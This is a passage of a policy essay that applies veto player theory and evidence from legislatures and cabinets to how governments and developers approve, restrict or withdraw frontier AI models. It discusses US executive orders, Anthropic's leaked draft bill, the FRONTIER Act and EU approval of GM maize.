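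Veto players' preferences also depend on what they believe policies will do, and those beliefs can change quickly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to Margaret Thatcher's, although neither favoured lower taxes for the rich in principle. Ganghof argues that they did so because finance ministers everywhere had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve. Australia's Senate could have vetoed the cuts, but the shift in beliefs had brought the veto players' preferences closer together.

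Players who share a goal may still want different policies. German parties and constitutional judges both accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties weigh it against budgets and elections, while the judges ask what is legally defensible. Tsebelis expects the parties that appoint judges to absorb them in most cases, but on German taxes the court became a crucial veto player. Similarly, an AI developer's safety committee and a government office might both sincerely want safe models but disagree about another month of tests, because only the developer would lose sales.

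Ganghof's next complaint is that veto players want office and credit as well as good policy. An opposition party may turn down a bill it mildly likes because the government would get the credit. He represents this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the status quo's distance from that ideal. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is always one, so players accept any improvement that is worth the trouble of making a change. On the single scale, the player at 60 is 40 points from the status quo. With a ratio of 0.6 it accepts a gap of only 24 points, so it refuses anything below 36. The range it shares with the player at 40 shrinks from 20–60 to 36–60. A player that gains from being seen to get things done can have a ratio above one. If the player at 15 had a ratio of two, it would accept settings up to 25, and its veto would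 no longer block every change.

An official who approves an AI model that later causes harm will probably face a public inquiry, while few people will notice if a useful model arrives three months late. Officials may therefore demand much more than a slight improvement before they approve a model, though they may demand less if their minister wants to announce a national success.

Ganghof also shows how researchers can adjust the number of veto players to fit the result. When the powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, one scholar divided the executive into several players, and the veto explanation still worked. A well-known index of constitutional obstacles to welfare spending gave strong federalism and strong second chambers double weight without a clear theoretical reason. This raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported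 the argument. Published indices include two to ten types of veto player, so a researcher is likely to find one that matches whatever they want to explain.

Ganghof concludes that veto player theory is better treated as a coherent framework than as a testable claim. If a test did not support the theory, researchers would be more likely to blame their measure of preferences than the theory itself.

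### How far Tsebelis answers him

In his 2002 book, *Veto Players*, Tsebelis allows that politicians may care about policy for its own sake, for ideological reasons, or only because they want to be re-elected. Whatever their motive, they end up with policy positions, and his analysis starts from those. This is a reasonable account of motives in general, but it doesn't address the party that likes a bill and votes against it to deny a rival the credit.

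Tsebelis also leaves out deals in which a player gives way now in return for a promise on another issue. He accepts that such deals happen but argues that including them would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. This omission leaves a large gap for AI, where a few companies deal with the same officials over one model after another. Anthropic's promises to government testers when Fable 5 returned may have been part of such a trade.

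His theory predicts that many veto players who are far apart will produce stability, but that having few veto players only makes change possible. A government that is free to change policy but doesn't is therefore consistent with the theory. This protects the theory from unfair tests, but it also leaves fewer ways to prove it wrong, which was part of Ganghof's complaint.

Tsebelis has since conceded, in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, that preferences depend on the subject and that nobody can assess them in advance across countries. His index of how hard constitutions are to amend therefore relies mainly on the written rules and adds up the majorities they require. Greece requires three fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in the next, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Anyone can calculate such a score before knowing the outcome, which helps answer the charge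 that the count is fitted to the result. But the index leaves out the ideological distance between the players. Tsebelis acknowledges that it counts a required referendum as an extra obstacle even where the voters' preferences lie between those of the two chambers and they would never reject what both had passed.

Ganghof and Schulze (2015), in *Vetospieler und Institutionen*, distinguish the pure theory from its application and its tests, which seems the right distinction. The pure theory's result that an added veto can't enlarge the winset is a matter of logic, and none of Ganghof's objections refute it. How much the added veto shrinks the winset depends on preferences that outsiders can seldom measure.

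Even the pure result holds only if the newcomer leaves everyone else's preferences unchanged. Suppose a nervous government office acting alone would block an AI model's release, but a testing institute joins the process and its results reassure the office. The extra approver has then made the release possible. Tsebelis's model leaves this effect out because it holds preferences fixed. That omission may be small for legislators with settled views, but it is serious for reviewers who are trying to find out whether an AI model is dangerous.

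### A yes-or-no release, and a choice of conditions

Part of the theory applies to a simple decision to release a model or hold it. There are only two outcomes, so the approvers can't compromise, and a single refusal empties the winset. If all the approvers judge the model by the same risk score and differ only in the highest score they will tolerate, the strictest one alone decides. How far apart the approvers are doesn't otherwise matter, because a slight objection is enough to block the release.

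When the approvers disagree about a yes-or-no question, both outcomes are in the core, so whichever one is the status quo stands. Each extra required consent therefore makes it harder to release a model before launch and harder to shut it down once it is running. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without other departments' consent. If the State, Defense and Energy departments had also needed to agree, the restriction would have been harder to impose, for better or worse. Veto players have to be counted separately for each decision, because the same organisation chart can give different numbers for releasing a model, withdrawing it and letting it return.

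The full theory, with its distances and compromises, applies to decisions about conditions, such as who gets access, how soon, and with which filters. GPT-5.6 was one such case, because the dispute was over how widely OpenAI should first launch it. Fable 5's return involved two scales, protection against misuse and usefulness for harmless coding.

If a developer can revise a rejected model and submit it again, a yes-or-no review becomes a choice of conditions for deployment. The decision to publish a model's weights is closer to a true yes-or-no choice, because nobody can tighten the conditions afterwards.

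Finding the winset for a real release requires knowing what each approver would accept. During the Fable 5 shutdown, even members of Congress had to ask what the Commerce Department would accept, so outsiders could not tell whether any version of the model would satisfy both the department and Anthropic.

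## Does it matter who proposes and what happens if nobody decides?

An outsider who knew every approver's limits still could not predict which conditions they would settle on. The winset usually contains many possible sets of conditions, and somebody has to propose one. *Veto Players* argues that predicting a particular policy in a legislature requires knowing who makes the offer and who can only react to it.

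### The power to make the offer

The actor who chooses the proposal is called the agenda setter. In the standard model, published by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978, the agenda setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a veto player refuses, the status quo continues. The agenda setter therefore offers the proposal closest to its own ideal that the veto players would accept.

Take the scale of release conditions again, from 0 (lax) to 100 (strict), and suppose that bodies with ideals of 30, 40 and 60 must all agree to a change. With the status quo at 20, all three accept anything from 20 to 40. A proposer at 30 offers 30 and gets it. A proposer at 60 would like 60, but the body at 30 refuses anything above 40, so the proposer offers 40. (At exactly 40 the body at 30 is no better or worse off than before, and the model assumes that it then says yes.)

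| Status quo | What all three accept | Proposer at 30 gets | Proposer at 40 gets | Proposer at 60 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 to 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 to 60 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

The worse the status quo is for the body at 30, the worse a proposal it will accept, and the more the proposer at 60 can ask for. With a status quo of 0, the proposer gets its ideal policy of 60. The body at 30 is then still 30 points from its ideal, as it was under the status quo.

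McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, draw the same lesson for American presidents. In their model, when Congress has to make concessions to avoid a veto, it concedes just enough to leave the president no worse off than under the old law, so the veto alone gives the president little influence. They tested the model on bills from 1961 to 1986, using roll-call votes to place presidents, proposers and bills on a left–right scale. The data supported the model's basic structure but contradicted several of its predictions. They suspect that presidents influence what Congress proposes, or that Congress doesn't know exactly what a president will sign.

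That uncertainty gives a veto player a reason to bluff. If the body at 30 can convince the proposer at 60 that its ideal is 25, it will seem unwilling to accept anything above 30. The proposer then offers 30, the body's true ideal. An early refusal makes the bluff more believable. McCarty predicted in earlier work that presidents have most reason to veto early in their terms, when a reputation for toughness can still affect many later bills. A government office that expects to review a new AI model every few months would have a similar reason to be difficult about the first few.

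### Who proposes an AI release

Developers usually make the proposal. They decide when a model is ready, which safeguards it has and who gets it first, and everyone else reacts. How much power this gives them depends on what happens if others reject the proposal.

Suppose release conditions are placed on a scale of strictness where 100 means the model stays unreleased, and a developer's ideal is 10 while a government office's is 70. If the developer may release on its own terms unless it agrees to others, the conditions stay at 10 whatever the office offers. If the model stays unreleased until both agree and the developer makes the offer, it offers 40, which the office will accept because 40 is as close to its ideal as 100 is. If the office makes the offer instead, it can ask for 70, because the developer prefers that to no release. The same preferences can therefore lead to 10, 40 or 70,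 depending on who makes the offer and what happens without an agreement.

The Fable 5 shutdown changed the fallback if Anthropic and the government failed to agree. Before 12 June 2026, the model would stay on sale with Anthropic's own safeguards, but after the Commerce Department's letter it would stay off the market. Hours before the letter, Anthropic had turned down a request to withdraw the model. Afterwards, it made concessions to get the model back on sale. Outsiders don't know who drafted the terms of the return, so they can't tell whether the department got everything it could have asked for.

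### Who decides which models count

An actor can also control the agenda by keeping things off it. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The test for this designation is classified. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its WSGR Data Advisor that the order doesn't define the "advanced cyber capabilities" the test is meant to measure, and that developers will see results only "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees with the label therefore has little basis for challenging it.

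The firm considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, the power that Commerce used against Fable 5. So although the label doesn't stop a release, the NSA may in effect be choosing which models face a real veto. A high threshold would leave some models with no outside review. The NSA seems to want to avoid that, since its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the finished framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

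Published criteria would take some of this power away from whoever applies them. In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers could work out for themselves whether they were covered, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. But a small company with a dangerous model could fall outside these criteria, while a test of the model's capabilities might catch it.

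### Vetoes protect the default

The default determines whether a model is released or held when the approvers do not decide. Suppose each of three bodies independently favours releasing a model with probability 0.8. If the default is to hold the model and all three must approve its release, it is released with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. If the default is to release it and all three must agree to block it, it is blocked with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and released the other 99.2% of the time.

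| Number of bodies | Released if all must approve | Released if all must agree to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 99.97% |

Both columns have the same bodies with the same opinions. Each additional veto makes the default more likely to prevail, so adding vetoes makes oversight stricter when the default is to hold and more lenient when the default is to release. Someone who proposes "another check" on AI without saying what it is a check on could be proposing either stricter or more lenient oversight.

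Assuming that reviewers decide independently exaggerates the gap, because reviewers who read the same test results will tend to agree. If they always agreed, every release rate in the table would be 80%. A two-of-three vote also removes the gap, because the model is released 89.6% of the time whether the vote is to approve or to block, provided that all three vote.

In a third arrangement, the model is released unless someone objects, and any one body can block it. If every objector acts in time, the chance of release is 51.2%, the same as when every body must approve. But blocking takes effort, evidence and some nerve. If each body that objects follows through only half the time, the chance of release rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The United States and the European Union both work roughly like this today. The Commerce Department and the European Commission can each act alone against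 a model, and until one of them does, the developer's decision stands.

Holding a model until someone approves it is rarer. Google DeepMind's framework holds models with dangerous capabilities until someone inside the company approves them. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), senior Trump administration officials considered mandatory licensing before release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Executive Order 14409 ruled that out for its own framework. Several proposals in Congress keep release as the default and differ on how hard a block should be. A House bill of July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

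### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and only if the harm would exceed $1 billion in damage or involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

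The Commerce Department could not impose the block itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Commerce and a judge would therefore both have to agree to block a model. If each would independently object to one model in five, together they would block one in 25. The true figure would probably be higher, because the judge would hear Commerce's evidence, but a judge who owes the department no deference is still a second veto player.

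Commerce would also control the agenda, because the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, but if the department did nothing, no judge would see the case. Bullock noted in July that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

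Safety advocates objected strongly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. Bullock objected that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examine. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

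Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July that would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its auditors would need licences. But the discussion draft that preceded the bill also had a gap. Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate, since the penalties were for things like failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to records. Representative Lori Trahan's office signalled that it might fix this.

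Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. But he accepted that too strict a standard could leave the power unused in a real emergency. He said the harm threshold was taken from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He added that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers.

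If Commerce kept its export-control power, it could still send another letter like the one in June, and the court procedure would be a second way to block a model. The critics' claim that the bill makes dangerous models harder to stop would then apply mainly to the states, other agencies and the courts. If the bar on suspensions overrode export controls, the critics would be right about the whole system. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state law, and it would help if the text also settled whether the bar overrides export controls.

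Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, thinks the comparison with workplace safety fails because some AI mistakes can't be undone. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards, through a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge in court. The administration already took Fable 5 down, but in what Mowshowitz calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion".

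One option in Anthropic's June framework is a version of this idea. It lets an agency impose a provisional remedy when a catastrophe is imminent, and the remedy lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. This seems better than making the government win in court first, because wrongly blocking a hosted model deprives users of access for some days, while no judge can recall a model whose weights are already public. It also seems better than what happened in June, when a block lasted 18 days without the government having to show a judge any evidence.

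To prevent overreach, another option in the framework would let the agency act only on listed violations and not on its own assessment of the risk. One violation would be a finding, by the developer or an independent evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. If neither made such a finding and the developer had done its paperwork, the agency could not act. This option is riskier than it looks because an evaluator chosen by the developer would have a say in whether anyone could propose a block. To counter "evaluator shopping", the framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

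### Vetoes over the rules themselves

A veto over one release can hold back a model, while a veto over changing the rules for all releases keeps the current rules in place, whether they are strict or lax.

In the earlier example, one body at 15 was enough to keep the release conditions at a lax 20. If the conditions stood at 50 instead, a body at 60 would refuse to loosen them. Someone who wants strict oversight should therefore want many vetoes over rule changes only once the rules are strict. But frontier AI models keep changing even when the rules don't, so a rule that requires the same tests every year gets weaker in practice as models gain abilities the tests don't cover.

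California's AI transparency law requires little and could stay that way. Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more under the law as written. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits, but Bullock notes that it gives no agency explicit power to specify what a proper audit involves.

The leaked Anthropic draft would do something similar nationally. Hashim reports that it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that it overrides the state laws on frontier AI. Stronger rules would then have to get through the House, the Senate and the president, each a veto point. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding the states should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Anthropic's June framework was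 more flexible because it envisaged agency rulemaking, with safeguards against too much discretion. Cimino said the company would revise the draft to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

The FRONTIER Act's discussion draft gave federal officials broad power to write and update the detailed rules. That leaves the executive branch as the only veto player, whereas the Anthropic draft leaves several. The rules could therefore keep up with the technology, but an administration that wanted weaker rules could also change them quickly. Letting an agency update rules is worthwhile only if its likely changes are better than the rules Congress would otherwise leave in place, which depends on who runs the agency.

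The discussion draft also overrode state laws on AI development for only three years. The states would then get their powers back unless Congress acted, so deadlock would no longer preserve the federal arrangement. As the date approached, developers who fear fifty sets of state rules would have more to lose from deadlock, so a proposer who wanted stronger federal rules could ask for more.

### When silence counts as an answer

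A deadline is of little use unless a rule sets what happens when it passes. The US Constitution uses both possible defaults, approval and rejection. If the president neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law. But if Congress has adjourned and this prevents the bill's return, the bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto. McCarty and Poole count 1,067 pocket vetoes and 1,448 regular ones from 1789 to 1992, so about two in five vetoes happened through inaction.

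Blocking something by inaction can be more powerful than rejecting it explicitly. A president who returns a bill must state objections, and Congress can override the veto, as it did 104 times in that period. Congress cannot override a pocket veto and has to start again with a new bill. Similarly, if an AI reviewer's silence blocked a release, the reviewer could stop a model without giving a reason that anyone could check or appeal.

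If silence counts as approval, an understaffed reviewer would let models through unexamined, and a developer could gain by submitting late, answering questions slowly or sending more documents than the reviewer can read. Starting the review period only when the file is complete would help, but whoever decides what counts as "complete" can then stall.

Whether a reviewer's silence counts as a yes or a no matters a lot, even when reviewers usually meet the deadline. Suppose that all three reviewers must approve, each favours release with probability 0.8, and each misses the deadline one time in ten. The model is released 37% of the time if silence counts as no and 55% of the time if it counts as yes.

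Under Executive Order 14409, silence in effect counts as approval, because nothing in the order lets officials refuse a release or extend their 30 days of early access. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. But the order sets no deadline for first deciding whether a model is covered, as the WSGR Data Advisor points out. A developer that asks and gets no answer can legally release its model, but Commerce could still intervene.

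Anthropic's provisional block has the opposite default. If no court upholds the block in time, the model returns to the market. The government would have to present its evidence promptly, but a slow court could let a dangerous model return without anyone deciding that it was safe.

A rule could make limited access the default whenever reviewers miss a deadline, as a middle option between full release and no release. GPT-5.6, for example, spent 13 days with around 20 companies while testing continued. Defenders would get some use from the model, and fewer people could misuse it than after a full release. By Romer and Rosenthal's logic, a fallback acceptable to both sides also weakens whoever makes the offer, since neither side has to accept bad terms to avoid something worse. Limited access wouldn't work for open weights, because any early recipient could pass on a copy.

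## What does evidence from national legislatures show?

The argument so far has rested on logic and invented numbers. Researchers can test it against real decisions in legislatures by counting the laws that pass and estimating how far apart the parties are. The results support the theory in some settings but not in others.

### Labour laws and reforms in Western Europe

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested his own theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments produced fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically. Governments produced more when they stayed in office longer and when they differed more from the previous government.

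Tsebelis could not determine where the status quo stood before each law, because a single law might change several policies that earlier governments had settled separately. A law on workers' health, for example, might change accident compensation, maternity leave and the burden of proof after an injury. He therefore predicted that, on average, veto players spread across the political spectrum should block change from almost any starting point, unless the existing law is so outdated that they all want to move it in the same direction.

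His sample was small, at 75 laws, or about one per country every two years. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, assembled about 5,600 reforms from 13 countries over 20 years, starting in the mid-1980s. They read more than 1,000 country reports, mostly by the Economist Intelligence Unit, and recorded each concrete change in social, labour, economic and tax policy. The average country made about 18 changes a year. The researchers used election manifestos to measure how far apart the governing parties were.

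Whether a governing party really has a veto depends on the type of cabinet. In a minimal winning cabinet, the parties together hold a majority and would lose it if any one of them left. An oversized cabinet has at least one party whose votes it doesn't need for a majority, and a minority cabinet needs votes from outside the government. The consent of all the governing parties is therefore both necessary and sufficient to pass a law only in a minimal winning cabinet.

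Angelova and colleagues found that, across all cabinets, the distance between governing parties made no detectable difference to the number of reforms. When they then looked separately at minimal winning cabinets, about half the sample, greater distance reduced reform in that group but had no clear effect in the rest.

| Change | Effect on reforms per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Governing parties one point further apart, minimal winning cabinet | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
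| Governing parties one point further apart, other cabinets | +0.5 | −0.7 to +1.7 |
| Government one point further from its predecessors | +1.9 | +0.7 to +3.1 |
| Economy shrinks over the year | +3.4 | +1.1 to +5.7 |
| Unemployment above 11.6% | +3.3 | +0.1 to +6.4 |

On this scale, governing parties were 1.1 points apart on average and 4.6 at most. A minimal winning cabinet with a very high internal distance would make about 5.6 fewer reforms a year than one with no internal distance, as in a one-party government, a drop of 32% relative to the average.

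This is more convincing than the practice Ganghof complained about, in which researchers redefine the veto players until the theory fits, because the same pattern had already appeared in Tsebelis's 1999 data, where the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. But it counts against one of Tsebelis's assumptions. He had argued that every governing party has a veto in practice, since overruling a partner can break up a coalition, and that minority governments usually sit in the political centre, where they can find allies on either side. His critics reply that a small party can't threaten much by leaving a government that doesn't need it, and that the opposition parties a minority government relies on may hold the real veto. According to Angelova and colleagues, Curini and Zucchini got a much better fit when they counted those supporting parties as veto players.

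The effect also explains only a modest part of why some governments reform more than others. Adding veto players and cabinet type to a model that already included the economy and changes of government raised its fit from 0.301 to 0.313 on a scale of 0 to 1. A minor job subsidy and a deep pension cut also count equally, so the count can't show whether divided coalitions make smaller changes as well.

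### Budgets, ministers and treaties

Other tests give mixed results. Tsebelis and Chang, as summarised by Angelova and colleagues, found that the budgets of 19 rich countries from 1973 to 1990 changed less when veto players were further apart. A study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect of the same kind.

*Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) considers the power to propose policy as well as the power to block it. It covers unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 countries between 1973 and 2000, and assumes that ministers control what their departments propose. Ministers moved policy towards their own party's aims only when the veto players' positions were fairly close, and their influence declined as the distance grew.

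The veto player model did worse on treaties. *Partisan politics and treaty ratification* (Boockmann, 2006) examined when 17 countries ratified conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. A model in which the party that holds the relevant ministry decides fitted better than the veto player model. Ratification is closer to an AI release decision than most lawmaking is, because a government receives a finished text and either accepts it or doesn't. If the result carries over to AI oversight, a formal right to object may matter less than which office is responsible for the decision.

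### Bills that never meet a veto

Another weakness of legislative records is that politicians settle many disputes before a bill reaches parliament. *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, by Däubler, shows how much this can hide. He followed 341 bills on pensions, family benefits, care and other welfare entitlements introduced in Belgium, Germany and the UK between 1987 and 2003. Cabinets introduced 146 of them, and members or groups of the governing parties outside the cabinet introduced the other 195. Däubler used event-history analysis, which estimates how long bills take to become law and takes into account those that never do.

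Floor bills took longer, and were less likely to pass, when the government had more parties or when those parties were further apart. An upper chamber also delayed them when the opposition controlled it and the bill required its consent, but neither condition had a clear effect alone. None of these factors affected cabinet bills.

Parliament passed 95.9% of the cabinet bills and 25.1% of the floor bills. Cabinets still face vetoes, but these can take effect before a bill reaches parliament. Ministers from every governing party have usually agreed to a cabinet bill by then, and a cabinet that expects trouble in the upper chamber can consult the opposition first or drop the idea. Däubler had no data on this earlier stage, so he could not measure how long the bargaining took or how many proposals were dropped.

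He also found, unlike Tsebelis, that the number of governing parties predicted delay slightly better than the distance between them, although the theory treats distance as the better measure.

### Gridlock in the US Congress

The United States has had the same three institutional veto players throughout the period studied, so researchers can use it to see what changes while the number of veto players stays constant.

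Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, measured deadlock in each two-year Congress from 1947 to 2012. Binder drew the agenda from unsigned editorials in the New York Times and counted an issue as salient if the Times wrote about it at least four times during a Congress. Binder then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on each salient issue. The deadlock score is the share of these issues still unresolved when that Congress ended.

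Deadlock reached 71% in 2011–12, tying with 1999–2000 for the worst record of the period, but was only 34% in 2001–02. In Binder's statistical model, deadlock is higher when the parties are more polarised and when the House and Senate disagree more. Both are forms of distance between decision-makers, so this is good evidence that the same institutions can deadlock more or less often depending on who occupies them.

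Party control of those institutions mattered less than one might expect. In his 1991 book *Divided We Govern*, David Mayhew counted landmark laws since 1946 and found that Congress didn't pass significantly more of them when one party held both Congress and the White House. In Binder's data, divided control increased deadlock, but the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. One reason was the Congress of 2003–04, which left 60% of salient issues unresolved even though Republicans controlled the House, Senate and White House. The average under one-party control was 40%. Binder suspects that the Senate minority's use of the filibuster (prolonged debate) has made one-party control less useful.

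The score can overstate or understate stalemate. It counts every unresolved issue as a failure, even if no available bill would have improved on existing law, and it counts weak compromises as successes. For example, Congress used to fund highways for several years at a time, but the 2012 bill funded them for only two and still counted as a success. Binder thinks the true level of stalemate in 2011–12 was probably above 71%.

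### Vetoes preserve good and bad policies alike

Some economists have argued that many veto players cause high deficits, because each one protects its own spending and nobody has enough reason to save. Veto player theory instead predicts that countries with many veto players will keep whatever deficits they already have.

Tsebelis cites two studies that favour his version. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep the same deficit patterns. Italy, with high debt, kept running high deficits, while Switzerland, with low debt, kept them low. Countries with one-party governments changed their patterns more easily. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal systems, which tend to have more veto players, were associated with low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones.

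Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010) explain how this can happen within a coalition. When money is short, parties with distant views can't agree on what to cut, so they may cut nothing. When money is plentiful, they can't agree on where to spend more, and each can block the others' plans.

These findings support the earlier point that vetoes over standing rules for AI would preserve lax rules as readily as strict ones.

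### What crises do to reform

In theory, a crisis can break a deadlock by making the status quo worse for everyone, and the European data fit this. In Angelova and colleagues' simplest model, governments made about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. American lawmakers also moved quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Eight of the 35 salient issues in that Congress came directly from the attacks, and Congress and the president acted on all eight, but they deadlocked on just under half of the rest.

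Crises can also bring veto players' preferences closer together. In *Government ideology and labour policy reform in good times and bad*, Bergman, Müller and Bäck (2024) classified 1,446 labour reforms in 13 countries between 1978 and 2017. In ordinary times, left-wing governments intervened more in the labour market while right-wing governments liberalised it, but in bad times both liberalised. The study didn't test veto players, but parties that would choose similar policies should find it easier to share power.

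Leibrecht and Scharler (2020), in *Veto players, market discipline, and structural fiscal consolidations*, tested the combination directly in 16 rich countries. They asked what makes a government adopt deliberate measures to reduce its deficit, which happened in about 39% of the years they studied. Ten more points on an index of political constraints, roughly the gap between the United States and Sweden, lowered the probability by about 11 percentage points. The effect shrank when investors demanded higher interest from a government than from the United States or Germany. High unemployment did not weaken it in the same way, so not every kind of hardship overcomes vetoes. (The index rates Sweden as the more constrained of the two countries, which is surprising given America's three institutional veto players and shows how much depends on the method of counting.)

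Pressure for reform may also fail until several obstacles weaken at once. Freier, in *The Political Economy of Germany's 'Agenda 2010' Reforms*, describes how organised economic interests, the federal system and divisions inside the government alternately blocked labour and welfare reform from 1983 to 2002. The reforms passed in 2003, when all three had lost the power to block them.

### How much of this applies to AI releases

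The evidence applies most directly to AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act has to get through the same Congress that Binder studied, where one party's control of both chambers and the White House would not guarantee action. A serious AI incident could speed up legislation, though perhaps only on the issues the incident raised.

This evidence applies less directly to decisions about individual models, partly because the timescales differ. Angelova and colleagues counted reforms by the year, and Binder counted unresolved issues by the two-year Congress, so the 18 days that Fable 5 spent offline and the 13 days of GPT-5.6's restricted preview would not appear as delays in either dataset. A few weeks hardly matter to a pension law that may last for decades, but they can be a large part of the time a frontier model has before a better one replaces it. A veto could therefore harm a developer and its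 customers even if its effect were too small to show up in statistics on lawmaking.

The 32% drop in European reforms shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI either. Coalition parties choose one another, usually agree on a programme before they take office, and may lose power together if they fail. A company's safety committee, the Commerce Department and the European Commission have no such ties, so they might deadlock more often than a coalition with similar disagreements. On the other hand, AI reviewers disagree partly about facts, and a good test can settle a factual dispute, unlike a quarrel over taxes. Nobody has measured how far apart AI reviewers' positions are, as researchers have for parties, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

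The stakes also differ, because a parliament can usually repair a bad law with another law, whereas no reviewer can recall a model's published weights. None of these studies assessed whether the blocked laws deserved to pass. A divided coalition that makes a third fewer reforms may have avoided some bad ones, and preventing a bad release would be the main purpose of a veto over a dangerous model.

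The effect of a crisis depends on what happens by default. A recession makes the existing law look worse, which helps people who want to change it. An accident with an AI model makes release look worse. If models are released unless somebody intervenes, an accident should make it easier for several bodies to agree on a withdrawal. If every approver must consent before release, an accident would make the next model more likely to be held back, even if it is safe.

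Two findings seem robust enough to apply to AI oversight despite these differences. One is that an organisation chart is a poor guide to how hard a decision will be to reach. This held in both European cabinets and the US Congress, and nothing about it is specific to legislation.

The other lesson comes from Däubler's cabinet bills. An approver that has never refused a model may be powerless, or developers may be changing or dropping their plans before they ask for approval. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 left no formal refusal on record, although the company said it had planned a broad release. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what a developer originally planned to release and when the developer first contacted the approver.

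## What happened where products or permits needed several approvals?

Delay is easier to measure for product and permit applications than for bills, because applications have a known filing date. They are also more like an AI release, since the applicant brings one product or plan and others decide whether it may go ahead. The cases below are a genetically modified maize in the EU, gene-therapy trials in the United States, American export licences, and the paperwork needed to start a firm in 85 countries.

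### A maize that governments could neither approve nor reject

In 2001 Pioneer, a subsidiary of the chemical company DuPont, applied for EU approval to grow its maize 1507, Chemistry World reports. Pioneer and Dow Chemical had developed the plant to resist insects such as the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae eat maize. Sixteen years after the application, the EU still had not decided whether to approve it.

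The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises on a crop's risks, the European Commission drafts a decision, and national governments vote on the draft. They can adopt or reject it only by a qualified majority, which gives larger countries more weight. If neither side reaches that majority, the Commission can approve the crop on its own.

Governments deadlocked over maize 1507 twice in 2005, before they voted on growing it. In September they deadlocked on importing it for uses such as animal feed, according to a Council text in Times Higher Education's *No Qualified Majority on GM Maize 1507* (2005). In December they deadlocked on its use in food (Times Higher Education, *Failure to reach agreement on GM maize Line 1507*, 2006). The Commission authorised the imports in November 2005 and the food use in March 2006.

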